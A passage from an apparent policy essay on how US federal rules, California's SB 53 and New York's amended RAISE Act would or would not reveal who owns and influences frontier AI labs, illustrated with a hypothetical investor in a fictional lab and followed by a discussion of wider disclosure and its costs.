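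Large companies were always exempt, so the register would never have listed a frontier lab's owners. It would have helped investigators identify who owned a small company that appeared among a lab's shareholders or a super PAC's donors.

**State AI laws** differ on whether developers must disclose their owners. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require them to name their owners. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, requires any large developer that operates a frontier model in New York to file an ownership statement with a state office from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A privately held developer must list everyone who holds an interest of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded developer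 only has to list those with 50% or more.

OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation while it is private, but probably nobody once it goes public. Anthropic is already public, so it wouldn't have to list Amazon or Google. xAI's filing might name only SpaceX. Musk has most of SpaceX's votes but less than half of its shares, and it isn't clear which would count as his interest.

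The fine for not filing a statement, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Anthropic recently earned that much in about three minutes. Developers have a much stronger reason to comply because they can't lawfully operate in New York without a current statement.

### What the rules would reveal about Ines Brandt

Suppose Brandt is an American who owns 12% of Tern in non-voting shares through a small Delaware company. As before, she owns data centres that Tern uses and spends money on elections through a super PAC.

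| Rule | What it would reveal | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Nothing, because she is American | Nothing |
| Merger review | Nothing, until her shares gain votes | A purchase that harms competition |
| The 5% rule | Nothing, because her shares have no votes | Nothing |
| Beneficial-ownership reporting | Nothing, because her company is American | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Nothing about owners | Nothing she has done |
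| RAISE Act | Her stake, but only if Tern is private | Nothing, if Tern files correctly |
| Tern's securities filings | The data centre contract, if Tern is listed and the contract is important enough | Nothing, if the filings are accurate |
| Election law | Her donations, unless they pass through a nonprofit | Illegal coordination with a candidate |

Even the rules that work would leave the evidence in separate places, and nobody has the job of putting it together. If Tern is private, New York learns about the patron's shares and the Federal Election Commission learns about her donations, but the contract may stay secret. If Tern goes public, investors can read about the contract, but her name comes off New York's list.

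No rule on the list would reveal that Tern's chief executive had promised Brandt a friendly regulator, or that Brandt had asked to use an unreleased model. Blocking everyone who invests in a lab, rents it computers and gives money to politicians wouldn't make sense either, because nearly all of them have ordinary commercial and political aims. Criminal law covers bribery and conspiracies to overthrow the government, but prosecutors would need evidence of what Brandt had agreed to do. An ownership record could only help them decide where to start looking.

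### Wider disclosure and its costs

New York could fix the oddest gap by extending the 5% threshold to listed developers and making clear that non-voting shares count. A more ambitious rule would require labs to report investors' and suppliers' rights as well as their stakes, including early access to models, loans the lab depends on, and contracts that would let a supplier switch off the machines the lab uses. The rule could use the EU's definition of a beneficial owner to cover people who invest through a front. A single regulator could then compare these reports with election records.

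The Treasury objected that ownership reporting burdened millions of law-abiding small businesses. That was a reasonable concern about a register of nearly every small company in the country, but a rule for large frontier developers would affect only a few firms, which already employ many lawyers.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Labs and suppliers don't want competitors to see their prices, and the Treasury has asked investors how its fast track should protect investors' information, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. Labs could file the sensitive parts privately, but that helps only if the officials who hold the file are willing to act. The file could even help a president planning a power grab, by identifying the few people whose cooperation a lab couldn't do without. Giving copies to state attorneys general, who don't answer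 to the president, would reduce the risk that officials ignored the file but not the risk that someone misused it.

Some investors would also rather not invest than reveal their interests. Anthropic could probably do without them, but a smaller lab might not find replacements, so strict disclosure rules could leave the market to a few dominant companies. Governments could limit this by applying the strictest rules only to the largest developers, whose models would also be the most useful in a power grab.
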